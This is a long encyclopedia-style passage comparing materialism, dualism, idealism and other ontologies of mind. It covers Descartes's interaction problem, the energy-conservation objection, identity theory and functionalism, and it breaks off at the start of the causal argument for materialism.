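# Materialism, dualism, idealism, neutral monism and mathematical or informational ontologies compared

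## What the rival ontologies claim and how they can be compared

Ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies what exists and what depends on what. An ontology is a particular account of what exists and which things are basic. One of the oldest disputes in the field is whether the world is fundamentally matter, mind, both, or something that is neither. Since the late twentieth century, some physicists and philosophers have proposed mathematical structure or information instead. Materialists, dualists and idealists were already arguing in ancient India. The dispute took its modern form in seventeenth-century Europe, when the new mechanical science described bodies in terms that seemed to leave no place for thoughts and feelings.

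When someone stubs a toe on a table leg, feels a sharp pain and cries out, almost everyone in the dispute accepts that there is a toe and a pain. They disagree about what the two ultimately are.

Materialists, also called physicalists, hold that everything concrete is physical or fully accounted for by physical facts. For them, a sore toe is a body of cells, made in turn of particles and fields, and the pain is activity in the nervous system or something that activity fully accounts for. Dualists agree about the toe but think the pain is something further and just as basic, whether it belongs to an immaterial mind or is an extra property of the brain. Idealists hold that experience is basic and that the toe consists of experiences or depends on them, perhaps those of the people who see and feel it, or those of God or the cosmos. Neutral monists hold that the toe and the pain both derive from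 something that is in itself neither mental nor physical.

The two newer proposals come largely from physics. The cosmologist Max Tegmark holds that the physical world is a mathematical structure. On this view, the toe and its owner are parts of that structure, and the pain is what it is like to be such a part. Informational ontologies derive the toe from information. The physicist John Wheeler, who coined the slogan "it from bit" for this idea, derived it from the yes-or-no outcomes of measurements. Some supporters of informational ontologies take the pain to be another pattern of information, while others take it to be what such a pattern is like from the inside.

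Panpsychists hold that the basic constituents of the physical world have minds or something like them. They are found among the supporters of several of these ontologies, and philosophers disagree about whether panpsychism should be classed as a separate one.

### Counting things and counting kinds

"Monism" and "dualism" are number words, so their meaning depends on what is being counted. *Monism* (Jonathan Schaffer, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) illustrates this with an example from the logician Gottlob Frege: the same piece of landscape is one copse and five trees. A materialist who counts individual things will find an enormous number, but one who counts the highest kinds to which those things belong will find only one. Idealists and neutral monists also count one highest kind. The relevant sense of monism here is therefore that there is one fundamental kind of thing, however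 many things there are. The name is also used for other doctrines, such as existence monism, which holds that there is exactly one concrete object, and priority monism, which holds that there are many but that only the cosmos as a whole is basic. Neither doctrine settles anything about mind and matter, since the one object could be material, mental or, as Schaffer notes, a single "world-person" with both physical and mental properties.

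Dualism is the view that the mental and the physical are both fundamental. Its two main forms, substance dualism and property dualism, rest on the distinction between substances and properties. A property is a feature of something, such as a toe's mass or redness, and needs a bearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) gives two traditional meanings of "substance": a thing that can exist by itself, and a unified thing that lasts through time. René Descartes, the standard example of a substance dualist, thought the mind was a substance in both senses. A property dualist holds that one substance, such as a living human body, has two irreducibly different sorts of property. The brain, for example, has both electrical activity and the felt quality of pain. By Schaffer's method of counting, this is monism about substances and dualism about properties. It still belongs with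 dualism because it treats the mental properties as fundamental.

The name "property dualism" is sometimes used for a weaker claim about vocabulary, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "predicate dualism" to distinguish it from genuine property dualism. For example, the word "hurricane" cannot be replaced with a description in the language of physics, because hurricanes do not all share one detailed physical make-up, yet each hurricane is only air and water in motion. Many materialists likewise say that the word "pain" is indispensable even though every pain is a physical event.

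### Being real and being fundamental

The dispute is about what is fundamental rather than what exists. Schaffer, in *On What Grounds What*, contrasts two conceptions of metaphysics. On the first, which Schaffer attributes to W. V. Quine, philosophers list what exists. On the second, which goes back to Aristotle, they put what exists in order, with the fundamental things first and then whatever derives from them. Schaffer answers "Of course they do!" to the question of whether numbers exist, and then asks whether they are fundamental.

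Most of the argument about mind and matter is, like Aristotle's metaphysics, about what is fundamental rather than what exists. A materialist can believe that pains exist, and an idealist can accept all the same physical objects as a materialist. The exceptions are eliminativists, materialists who deny that consciousness exists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fundamentality* (2018) distinguishes two senses of "fundamental". Something can be fundamental because it depends on nothing else, or because it belongs to a complete basis on which everything else depends. In Descartes's view, a human mind is not fundamental in the first sense, since nothing can exist without God, but a list of the basic ingredients of creation would be incomplete without minds. For comparing ontologies, it is enough to call something fundamental if nothing more basic makes it up or determines it in a way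 other than causing it.

### Grounding and supervenience

Grounding is the relation in which some facts hold because more basic facts hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) opens with truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. Picketing and striking are different properties, since workers can also strike by following every safety rule so carefully that nothing gets done. The picketing does not cause the strike, which has earlier causes, such as a quarrel over pay. The link is also more than a necessary connection, because the picketing trivially guarantees that two and two make four but does not explain it. The picketing is only a partial ground, because the strike also requires that the picketers work for the company. Materialists need full grounding, which means the physical facts must be enough for pain with nothing mental added.

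Supervenience is a looser relation. A supervenes on B when nothing can differ in A without differing in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) uses David Lewis's example of a dot-matrix picture, a grid in which each point either has a dot or lacks one. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but these features are, in Lewis's words, "nothing but patterns in the dots", and two pictures with the same dots in the same places cannot differ in symmetry. Materialists think of the physical facts as the dots and the pain as a feature of the picture, so an exact physical copy of our world would include the pain.

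Other monists can also use the materialist's image of a picture made of dots. For an idealist, the dots are experiences instead of physical facts, and a physical object such as a toe is a feature of the picture. For a neutral monist, the dots are neutral elements. A dualist needs dots of two colours, and the arrangement of one colour does not by itself fix the arrangement of the other.

Dualists can accept supervenience too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), almost everyone accepts some version of the claim that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that there cannot be a mental difference without a physical one. The disagreement is over how strong the "cannot" is. A law of physics ties a metal's capacity to conduct heat to its capacity to conduct electricity, so one cannot vary without the other, though perhaps it could if the laws were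 different. But two identical grids of dots could not differ in symmetry under any laws of nature. Many dualists think brain and pain are connected in the first way, while materialists think they are connected in the second. The argument over zombies, imaginary physical duplicates of people without any consciousness, is about which view is right.

Even strong supervenience is not enough for materialism. In Kit Fine's well-known counterexample, the set whose only member is Socrates must exist if Socrates does, but a set is a very different sort of thing from a person. Pains could, in principle, likewise accompany brain states with absolute necessity and still be something else. Supervenience can also run in both directions. A perfect sphere, for example, cannot change its surface area without changing its volume, or its volume without changing its surface area. This is a serious defect when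 comparing ontologies, because a materialist and an idealist might agree about everything that varies together and disagree only about whether the physical or the mental is more fundamental.

Grounding has a direction, which is a good reason to prefer it, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that philosophers now appeal to it more often. Jessica Wilson objects that a bare claim of grounding leaves the interesting questions open, such as whether the pain has any effects. The objection seems fair, but it concerns how much grounding can explain, and the direction of dependence is worth stating even without an explanation.

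### Emergence and causal closure

People often say that consciousness "emerges" from the brain, which can mean two nearly opposite things. One is weak emergence, in which a feature is new or surprising but lower-level facts determine it. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, gives the example of gliders in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. In the Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, a glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. The rule doesn't include anything about travelling patterns, but anyone who knows it and the starting position can work out, step by step, where the glider will be.

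A strongly emergent feature is one that the lower-level facts do not settle without extra laws of nature. David Chalmers, the best-known living defender of dualism, thinks consciousness is the only clear case. On this view, a complete physical description of the person with the stubbed toe would not settle whether they feel pain. Settling that would also require psychophysical laws, which are basic laws linking physical states to experiences. Materialists can readily accept weak emergence, but if anything is strongly emergent, materialism is false.

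Chalmers's test for strong emergence is whether one could in principle deduce the higher-level truths from the lower-level ones. Some materialists reject that test for consciousness. They hold that the physical facts determine whether someone is in pain, even though nobody could deduce it from those facts by reasoning alone. They therefore don't think a failure of deduction would establish strong emergence.

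Causal closure is the claim that every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. If it is true, activity in the nerves and muscles is enough to cause a cry of pain, and the pain seems to play no part in causing it unless the pain is itself physical. A leading argument for materialism starts from this point.

### What each ontology has to explain

In *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers argues that any solution to the mind-body problem needs a satisfactory theory of the physical world, of consciousness, and of the relation between them. The first must explain why the table leg was there in the dark, unperceived, and why it behaves as physics predicts. The second concerns phenomenal consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to have an experience such as the pain. The third must explain why this injury goes with this feeling, and establish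 whether the feeling contributes to the cry.

When someone stubs a toe on a table leg and feels pain, each ontology explains some parts of the event more easily than others. Materialists can easily account for the table leg but struggle to explain the pain. Dualists accept both at face value and then have to explain how they are connected. Idealists who build the physical world out of observers' experiences can easily account for the pain, but they must explain why those experiences fit together so well across times and viewpoints if no independent table produces them. Neutral monists often start from the thought that physics describes only how things relate to one another, not what they are like in themselves. They must then say what their neutral something is and how a feeling comes out of it. Mathematical and informational ontologies share materialism's difficulty with the pain, and must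 also explain why a structure or a set of bits should amount to a thing on which anyone can stub a toe.

Philosophers usually leave mathematics out when they compare these ontologies. Chalmers defines idealism as the thesis that mental facts ground all concrete facts, and physicalism as the thesis that physical facts do. The word "concrete" excludes numbers, sets and other things that seem to have no location in space and time. Few physicalists want to claim that seven is prime because of how particles are arranged, and few idealists want to claim that it is prime because of what someone experiences. Supervenience doesn't help here, because seven is prime in every possible world, so its being prime supervenes trivially on physical facts, mental facts and any others.

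The restriction is sensible as long as the physical world and the mathematical realm are separate, but Tegmark denies that they are. If the physical world is a mathematical structure, the distinction between concrete and abstract can no longer justify the restriction, and the first question to answer is whether mathematical structures exist in their own right.

### What professional philosophers accept

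A 2020 survey, completed by 1,785 philosophers (23% of those invited), gives a rough idea of how many philosophers hold each view. Materialism is clearly the most popular, though its majority is thin. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, about 51% of those who answered a question on consciousness accepted or leaned toward a materialist view, 22% dualism and 8% panpsychism. The 51% combines functionalism (33%), roughly the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role; the identity theory (13%), on which mental states are brain states; and eliminativism (4.5%). Respondents could endorse several answers, so some may be counted twice; among those who picked only one, the total is 45%. On a separate, blunter question about the mind, 52% favored physicalism and 32% non-physicalism.

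The 7% for idealism comes from a question about the external world, where the alternatives were scepticism and "non-skeptical realism". Idealism was not an option on the consciousness question. The two questions also had different respondents, 1,020 for consciousness and 1,764 for the external world, but the wording matters more. Chalmers, who ran the survey with David Bourget, has admitted that the same question in the 2009 edition was worded as if idealists were anti-realists. Someone who believes that a table leg really exists in the external world, and that its inner nature is experience, might well have chosen "realism". Chalmers doubts that a better question would have raised the figure for idealism by much.

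Neither question offered neutral monism, a mathematical ontology or an informational ontology as an answer, so there are no figures for these three. The nearest thing to evidence on Tegmark's proposal is a PhilPapers question about abstract objects such as numbers. It found 38% for platonism, the view that such objects exist, and 42% for nominalism, the view that they do not.

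## Descartes's two substances and the problem of interaction

Most modern arguments about mind and matter start from René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Descartes held that there are two kinds of substance, body and mind, and that each can exist without the other. A body is an extended thing, which means that it takes up space, and its nature consists of size, shape, position and motion. A mind is a thinking thing, but "thinking" covers much more than reasoning. Descartes's list, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism and Mind*, includes doubting, willing, imagining and sensing, so the pain of a stubbed toe belongs to the mind. Earlier Western philosophers had usually argued that the intellect was immaterial, but Descartes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, extended the claim to all of consciousness.

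Descartes thought the mind was joined to the body more closely than a sailor is to a ship, because a person feels an injured toe, while a sailor finds out about a damaged hull by looking at it. He thought mind and body acted on each other mainly through the pineal gland, a small organ deep in the brain. In his account, an act of will moves the gland, which drives a fine fluid through the nerves to the muscles. In the other direction, light from an object forms an image on the gland, and the soul sees the object.

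### The argument from disembodiment

Descartes's best-known argument for two substances appears in the Sixth Meditation. In outline, it runs:

1. A person can conceive of their mind existing without their body.
2. If a person can conceive of this, it is possible.
3. So it is possible for the mind to exist without the body.
4. So the mind and the body are different things.

The first premise comes from Descartes's method of doubt. A powerful enough deceiver could give someone the experience of having a toe, a leg and a beating heart when none of them existed. The person might not even have a brain, but would still be having the experience. The last step is safer than it looks. Nothing can exist without itself, so if the mind were the body, it could not exist in the body's absence.

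Most of the difficulty is in step 2, which infers that something could really happen because someone can conceive of it. Descartes justified this step by appealing to God's power to bring about anything that a person clearly and distinctly conceives. Antoine Arnauld, one of the first readers of the *Meditations*, objected that someone can be certain that a triangle has a right angle and still doubt Pythagoras's theorem, even though the theorem must hold for every right-angled triangle. A person who conceives of a mind without a body may likewise have missed a connection. Philosophers still disagree about this step, now mostly when discussing Chalmers's zombies. Even if the argument works, it shows only that a mind could exist without a body, and it gives no reason to think that any mind ever does.

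Descartes also argued that bodies always have parts, whereas minds have none. It makes sense to speak of half a brain but not of half a desire. Since one thing cannot both have parts and lack them, he concluded that the mind is not the body. He added that losing a foot takes nothing away from the mind. Brain damage, however, can take away memory or speech. The argument also gives little support to immortality. Immanuel Kant pointed out that a mind without parts might still cease to exist as its powers gradually weakened to nothing.

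### Elisabeth's question

In May 1643 Elisabeth of Bohemia, an exiled princess, wrote to ask Descartes how a soul that only thinks can make a body move. She reasoned that one thing moves another by pushing it, and that the resulting motion depends on the push and on the surface of the thing that pushes. A push requires contact and a surface requires extension, but Descartes had denied that the soul has extension. She wrote that "contact seems to me incompatible with a thing's being immaterial" (translation quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*). Pierre Gassendi had already raised much the same difficulty.

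Descartes answered that people have one basic notion for bodies, another for the soul and a third for the union of the two. He thought Elisabeth's puzzle came from taking the notion of how bodies push one another and applying it to the union of soul and body. He compared the soul to heaviness as the scholastic philosophers had understood it. They took a stone's heaviness to be a real quality distinct from the stone, but never imagined it pressing on the stone with a surface.

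Elisabeth was unpersuaded, since Descartes himself thought this theory of heaviness was false. She wrote in June that she would find it easier to grant the soul matter and extension than to believe that an immaterial thing could move a body. Descartes then told her that people understand the union best through ordinary life, when they are not philosophizing. He added that she could think of the soul as extended, as long as she remembered that it does not keep other things out of its place. On 1 July she replied that her senses showed her that the soul moves the body, but not how.

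Elisabeth seems to have had the stronger argument. Descartes's own physics explained changes in bodies by contact, so it was fair for her to ask for the same kind of explanation of how the mind moves the body. But physics dropped this requirement within half a century, when Isaac Newton published a theory of gravity that gave a law of attraction without a mechanism. Explanations in physics still end in basic laws that have no underlying mechanism. If a basic law can link mass to gravity, the idea that one could link an act of will to a neuron is not absurd in itself.

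A related difficulty remains, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim called the pairing problem. Suppose two guns go off at once and two people fall dead. Each gun's position and the path of its bullet determine which death it caused. Now suppose two souls each decide at the same moment to raise an arm, and two arms go up. If souls have no location, it is hard to say what makes the first soul the cause of the first arm's movement. A dualist can answer that the pairing is a basic fact, which is not very satisfying, or can say that souls are located in space. Not every dualist has agreed with Descartes that they have no location.

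### The conservation of energy

In the 1690s Leibniz raised an objection based on the conservation of motion, which applies even if the soul can move the body without touching it. According to Leibniz, Descartes thought that the total quantity of motion in the world stays constant but that its direction can change, so the soul could steer the body without adding any motion. Leibniz argued that the total direction stays constant as well. In modern terms, momentum and energy are both conserved, and a soul that moved matter would apparently violate both laws.

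People usually state the objection from energy conservation for the whole universe: its total energy never changes, a soul acting on matter would change it, and so no soul acts on matter. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, replace this with a better version, partly because cosmologists doubt that the universe has a well-defined total energy. Their version uses a local law, that the energy in any region changes only by as much as flows in or out through its boundary. The law applies to a brain even though the brain constantly gains and loses energy through its blood supply. An immaterial mind that set off a nerve would violate the law by changing the energy in the brain without any corresponding flow across its boundary.

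The best dualist reply is that energy conservation applies only to isolated systems. A dualist who believes in interaction denies, in Robert Larmer's words, that the human body is "an isolated system". This reply agrees with the way physicists derive the law. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that a system conserves energy if the laws governing it are the same at every moment. The converse also holds, so conservation fails where the laws vary with time. If a mind acts on one brain at some moments and not at others, energy conservation should fail in that brain at those moments and continue to hold elsewhere.

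Cucu and Pitts therefore advise dualists to stop looking for ways to make interaction conserve energy. E. J. Lowe, for example, once suggested that the mind might act by slightly altering a constant of nature inside the brain, such as the charge on the electron, without creating any energy. Cucu and Pitts test the idea on a very simple physical field, which has a value φ at each place and time, and let *k* stand for the constant that the mind alters. They find that energy appears at each point at the rate

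$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varphi^{2}\,\frac{\partial k}{\partial t}$$

where the last factor is how fast *k* is changing. As long as *k* keeps still, the expression is zero and the energy balances. As soon as a mind changes *k*, energy appears or disappears wherever the field is not zero. Other proposals fare no better. W. D. Hart suggested that minds have energy of their own, which they can exchange for the physical kind, but nobody can say how large a change in a belief would pay for moving one gram at two metres per second.

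The reply succeeds against an a priori refutation. Someone who insists in advance that brains conserve energy exactly has already assumed that no mind acts on them, which is what the argument was meant to prove. An opponent can still say that conservation has held wherever anyone has checked, so we should expect it to hold in brains too. Cucu and Pitts agree that it would be unreasonable to make an exception for Venus, but they think brains are different because there are independent arguments for interaction. The reply is therefore only as good as those arguments. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield, who is not a dualist, remarks that the gains and losses of energy might be too small to notice, though he admits that dualists must show this.

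In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, physicists have trouble saying where gravitational energy is located, and many conclude that the theory has no proper local law of energy conservation. Robin Collins argues that, if they are right, the mind breaks no such law by acting on the body. Pitts (2019), in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, replies that relativity makes interaction harder. Einstein's equations come with four mathematical identities that any outside influence has to respect. If a single number at each point represents the mind's influence, the identities force that number to be the same everywhere and at all times. A human mind does not act on distant galaxies, so the number must be zero and the mind does nothing. The restriction weakens as the influence is given more components, and an influence with about five might escape it. These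 are toy models a long way from biology, but they do seem to refute Collins's argument.

### Looking at the neurons

If conservation of energy depends on whether minds act on brains, we have to study brains to find out whether it holds. Measuring a neuron's energy balance precisely enough would be extremely difficult, so it is more practical to ask whether every change in the neuron's firing has a sufficient physical cause. Many materialists think physiologists had settled this question by the middle of the twentieth century.

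Cucu (2023), in *Turning the Tables*, argues that the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. The paper examines self-initiated actions, such as lifting a finger unprompted. Activity before such an action seems to begin in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and to pass through the frontal and motor areas to the spinal cord and the muscles. Cucu asks what makes the first neurons in this sequence fire faster, and rejects each physical candidate. Outside stimuli use a different pathway, and hormones are too slow. The known chemicals that directly open the relevant channels in a neuron are drugs and poisons from outside the body. Random jolts from fast-moving molecules look too rare. In one frog preparation, a site where a nerve meets a muscle released its chemical signal spontaneously only once every 100 to 1,000 seconds. Quantum events do not seem to come in the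 right pattern. Cucu concludes that the energy behind the faster firing has no physical source and that a non-physical mind is the obvious alternative.

Cucu's rejection of pacemaker cells, which fire without being triggered, looks mistaken. Cucu doubts that the brain contains any and suggests that they exist only in the heart. But the review *Cellular and Synaptic Dysfunctions in Parkinson's Disease* describes neurons in several parts of the basal ganglia, where Cucu's sequence begins, as autonomous pacemakers. According to *Predicting the Responses of Repetitively Firing Neurons to Current Noise*, neurons in one of those parts, the subthalamic nucleus, keep firing when completely cut off from their inputs. Cucu also argues that pacemakers are too regular to produce actions people perform at irregular times. In a living brain, though, subthalamic neurons fire much more irregularly, presumably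 because of signals from other cells.

None of this explains why someone lifts a finger now instead of two seconds later, so part of Cucu's question remains open. In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues suggested that the timing depends on random fluctuations in the brain's background activity. Cucu answers that the mind might cause these fluctuations. That is possible, but then the observations don't favour either view. Cucu also has no measurement of missing energy. He infers it from the lack of a known mechanism, and he accepts that future research might find one. According to a 2025 revision in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim "clearly needs further investigation". At present, the lack of a known mechanism is very weak evidence for a soul.

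### Three ways of giving up interaction

A dualist who doesn't want to depend on future neuroscience can deny that mind and body act on each other. Nicolas Malebranche and Leibniz did so while keeping minds and bodies distinct. Baruch Spinoza denied both the interaction and the existence of two separate substances.

Malebranche held that only God is a true cause. When someone stubs a toe, the injury is only the occasion on which God produces the pain, and when the person decides to rub the toe, God moves the hand. This view, called occasionalism, applied to all of nature as well as to Descartes's problem of mind and body, since Malebranche thought that one billiard ball could not move another either. Its drawback is that created things do nothing. Nerves and brains are elaborate but have no effects, and God has to move a murderer's arm when the murderer decides to strike.

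Leibniz thought God had arranged everything in advance. Mind and body are like two clocks, made so well that they always agree though neither affects the other. The toe hits the table leg because of earlier physical events, and the pain occurs at the same moment because of earlier states of the mind. This pre-established harmony leaves the conservation laws intact and doesn't require God to keep intervening. But the pain would have occurred even if there had been no toe. Johann Peter Reusch, an eighteenth-century German philosopher, objected that the theory made bodies superfluous, so God would have had no sufficient reason to create them. This is awkward for Leibniz, who held that nothing exists without a sufficient reason. He could partly avoid the objection, because he came to think that bodies themselves depend on mind-like substances, but that moves his view towards idealism.

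Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677) argues that there is only one substance, which Spinoza calls God or Nature. It has infinitely many attributes, or basic ways of being, and humans know two of them, thought and extension. A person's mind and body are the same thing under these two attributes, so the injury in the nerves and the pain are a single event, and their coordination needs no explanation. Spinoza still denies that a thought can explain a movement, or a movement a thought, because each attribute has its own complete chain of causes.

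Spinoza's view is monism about substances, but thought and extension remain equally basic, so some of the original puzzle returns. It is still unclear why one thing should have two natures, neither of which explains anything in the other. His view also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. It implies that human beings are not substances in their own right, that nobody could ever have acted differently, and that everything in nature, even a table leg, has a mental side of some kind.

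### Substance dualism now

Most present-day substance dualists have gone back to the view that mind and body interact. Richard Swinburne, Charles Taliaferro and William Hasker are among the best known. Few present-day substance dualists defend Descartes's theory unchanged. Lowe held that a human being involves two substances, a body and a person, and that the person is not purely mental. Cucu takes the body to be an inseparable part of the soul and not a substance in its own right. Martine Nida-Rümelin defends a single, lasting, immaterial subject without claiming that it could exist alone.

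Some of their arguments are new versions of Descartes's claim that the mind has no parts. Geoffrey Madell compares people with ordinary objects. If a carpenter had made a certain table with 5% different wood, would it have been the same table? There may be no real answer beyond how much of the wood is the same. But if Jones asks whether he would have existed had a slightly different sperm cell been involved in his conception, it seems that the answer must be yes or no, since it is hard to see how 85% of him could have existed. If that is right, Jones is not made of parts in the way a table or a body is. The argument depends on the feeling that there must be a yes-or-no answer, and a materialist can say that this feeling is misleading.

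Many philosophers of mind take property dualism seriously but consider substance dualism outdated. Property dualism is safer in one way, because a mental property of a brain is already paired with that brain. But the conservation objection applies to both, as Cucu and Pitts stress. If the felt quality of pain makes neurons do anything that their physical properties would not have made them do, energy is not conserved, whether the quality belongs to a soul or to the brain. A property dualist can avoid this objection by saying that the feeling has no effects, but then pain never makes anyone cry out, and how a brain produces something non-physical is still unexplained.

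Ralph Weir goes further and argues that dualists of any kind must accept that the mind can exist by itself. Even Chalmers, whose work did much to revive property dualism, has since expressed a preference for substance dualism. Dualists who infer that a body could exist without consciousness, because they can conceive of it, need a reason not to infer in the same way that consciousness could exist without a body. One possible reason is that a mind may need a body to remain the same mind over time, in which case a lasting mind without a body is not really conceivable.

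## Materialism: the mind as the brain or as what the brain does

Materialists avoid the problem of how an immaterial mind moves a body, but they still have to explain what a pain is. The ancient Greek philosopher Democritus held that only atoms and empty space exist, and eighteenth-century French materialists such as La Mettrie described human beings as complicated machines. None of them could say much about which part of the body a pain was. In the first half of the twentieth century, many materialists were behaviourists, who explained mental states as behaviour or tendencies to behave. They took an itch, for example, to be a temporary tendency to scratch.

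Two later proposals have lasted better. Identity theorists hold that a pain is a process in the brain. Functionalists hold that a pain is whatever does a certain job in a creature, and that something in the brain does that job in humans.

### Sensations as brain processes

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place accepted the behaviourist account of knowing and wanting but thought it failed for sensations and mental images, which seem to go on inside people. He suggested that these are brain processes. Most philosophers at the time thought they could rule this out by logic alone, because the word "pain" does not mean "brain process" and people can describe their pains without knowing that they have brains.

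Place replied that the word "is" has more than one use. "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition. One has to look to find out whether "His table is an old packing case" is true, because "table" does not mean "packing case", but if it is true, the table and the packing case are the same object. In the same way, a cloud is a mass of water droplets, though a child can recognize a cloud without having heard of droplets.

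A correlation alone does not show that two things are the same thing. The tides vary with the phases of the moon, but a high tide is not a phase of the moon. People accept that lightning is a motion of electric charges, and Place thought they accept this because the charges explain why observers see a flash. By the same standard, neuroscientists could show that a pain is a brain process by showing that the process explains what people report when they say they are in pain.

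Colours seem to be an obstacle for materialism. Someone who looks away from a bright light may see a green after-image, although nothing in front of them or in their brain is green. Place thought this was a problem only for those who commit what he called the phenomenological fallacy, the mistake of treating a description of an experience as a description of an object on a screen inside the head. A person who reports a green after-image means that they are having the sort of experience they normally have when they look at a green patch of light, and that experience does not itself have to be green.

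J. J. C. Smart defended the same theory in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), mainly for its simplicity. Scientists were explaining more and more of what organisms do in physical and chemical terms, and Smart could not believe that sensations would be the one exception. A dualist needs extra laws to connect sensations with brains. Smart expected the basic laws of nature to relate simple things such as particles, but these extra laws would relate a sensation to an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons. He called sensations attached to the world by such laws "nomological danglers", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Herbert Feigl.

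Smart admitted that no experiment could decide between his theory and epiphenomenalism, the view that brains produce experiences which then have no physical effects. He compared epiphenomenalism to the theory of the Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse, who held that God had created the earth about 6,000 years ago with the fossils already in the rocks. Nothing could refute Gosse's theory, but it left millions of facts about fossils unexplained. The comparison seems unfair to dualists. Smart assumed that they would need many separate laws linking brains to experiences, but a dualist who found a few simple laws would leave much less unexplained than Gosse did.

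Smart also considered an argument similar to Descartes's argument from disembodiment: he could imagine turning to stone and still having aches. He replied that he could equally imagine that lightning is not electrical, even though it is. He thought the identity of sensations with brain processes was contingent, meaning it could have been otherwise. In the 1970s Saul Kripke argued that no true identity of this sort is contingent. If lightning is an electrical discharge, there could not have been lightning without one, and people who think they are imagining it are imagining something that only looks like lightning. This explanation does not work for pain, because anything that feels exactly like a pain is a pain. Materialists therefore need another explanation of why pain without a brain seems possible, and they need it for the zombie argument as well.

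Smart worried most about the objection that even if a pain is a brain process, people recognize it by how it feels, and the feeling might be a non-physical property of the process. He answered that reports of experience are "topic-neutral". Someone who reports an orange after-image is saying roughly that something is going on in them like what goes on when they see an orange in good light. This leaves open what is going on, just as "someone is in the room" leaves open whether that person is the doctor. The answer works only if people can notice that two experiences are alike without being able to say in what respect, and Smart was not sure that they can. A person with a stubbed toe also seems to know more than that their present state resembles some others.

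### Pain in a human and an octopus

Kripke's argument and the worry about properties are both about how pain feels. Many materialists gave up the identity theory because of a different problem, which concerns the range of creatures that can be in pain.

Place and Smart claimed that pain in general is a type of brain process. A weaker claim is that each particular pain, such as the one Jones has now, is some event in Jones's nervous system. Gozzano and Hill, in *New Perspectives on Type Identity*, call this a claim about "tokens", or individual events, rather than types. It is too weak for materialists. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a property dualist can accept it and add that the event in Jones's brain also has a non-physical property. Place and Smart's stronger claim, if true, rules out dualism about pain.

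In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Hilary Putnam pointed out that the claim about types requires a single physical and chemical state that the brain of every creature in pain is in, and that no creature free of pain is ever in. Putnam took it as certain that octopuses feel pain. They are molluscs whose ancestors parted from ours more than 500 million years ago, and much of their nervous system is in their arms. Putnam conceded that evolution might have produced the same state twice, since octopuses and mammals have strikingly similar eyes that evolved from different kinds of cell. But for the identity theory to be true, the same thing would have to have happened for hunger and every other mental state the two share, and again for any animals on other planets. The idea that physically different states can amount to the same mental state is now called multiple realizability.

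Putnam proposed that to be in pain is to be in a functional state, which means a state that a creature is in because of how its inner workings are organized, whatever they consist of. He described the organization with a machine table. For each combination of an inner state and a sensory input, the table gives the probabilities of what the creature will do and which state it will enter next. Here is a toy example for an animal with only two states, A and B:

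| Present state | Input: damage to a limb | Input: no damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pulls the limb away and enters B | Goes on feeding and stays in A |
| B | Pulls the limb away and stays in B | Guards the limb; 10% chance of returning to A |

The table doesn't specify what B consists of. In a human it might be activity in the spinal cord and the cortex, and in an octopus activity in an arm and the central brain. Both animals are in B if damage puts them in a state that makes them guard the limb and then slowly wears off. The table for a real animal would be much larger. Putnam required that the creature have something like preferences, learn from experience, and rank inputs that signal damage very low among its preferences. On his account, a creature with this organization is in pain when it receives such inputs.

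Putnam's proposal is a form of functionalism, since it identifies pain by its causal role. Unlike behaviourists, functionalists can say that a pain causes other inner states, such as a wish for it to stop, and that two people may behave differently because they have different beliefs about the same injury. Functionalism does not imply materialism, because, as Putnam noticed, a body with a soul could follow a machine table as well as a body alone could. A materialist therefore has to add that physical states play all the causal roles.

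David Lewis and David Armstrong started from the same point but held that "pain" is a name for whatever state plays the role. Since a brain state plays it in humans, pain in humans is that brain state. Lewis allowed that pain might be something else in another species. Putnam held that humans and octopuses in pain share the same functional state, while Lewis held that they have different states that play the same role.

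Identity theorists have questioned whether pain is the same in different species. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that the case for multiple realizability depends on describing mental states coarsely and brain states finely. If "pain" covers both a burnt finger and an injured tentacle, it seems fair to describe nervous systems just as broadly, and neuroscientists routinely identify the same brain areas in different mammals. This is a good reply for humans and monkeys, but it is less convincing for octopuses, whose nervous systems are laid out quite differently, unless their pain turns out to be just as different from ours.

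A more serious difficulty is that a system might play the role without feeling anything. In 1978 Ned Block asked readers to imagine the people of China, connected by radio, each doing a small part in carrying out the machine table of a human mind. According to functionalism, the whole system would sometimes be in pain. Putnam, thinking of swarms of bees, had already excluded such cases by requiring that a creature that feels pain have no parts with the same kind of organization. But if the organization produces the pain, it is hard to see why it should stop doing so when the parts have feelings of their own. Some functionalists accept that Block's system would be in pain.

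### The causal argument

Simplicity is a modest reason for accepting materialism, since dualists think that consciousness is exactly what the simpler theory leaves out. Many materialists rely instead on an argument about causes. Sophie Gibb, in *Physical Determinability*, who is a dualist herself, sets out a version like this:

1. Mental events have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
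3. Physical effects do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So the mental events that have physical effects are physical events.

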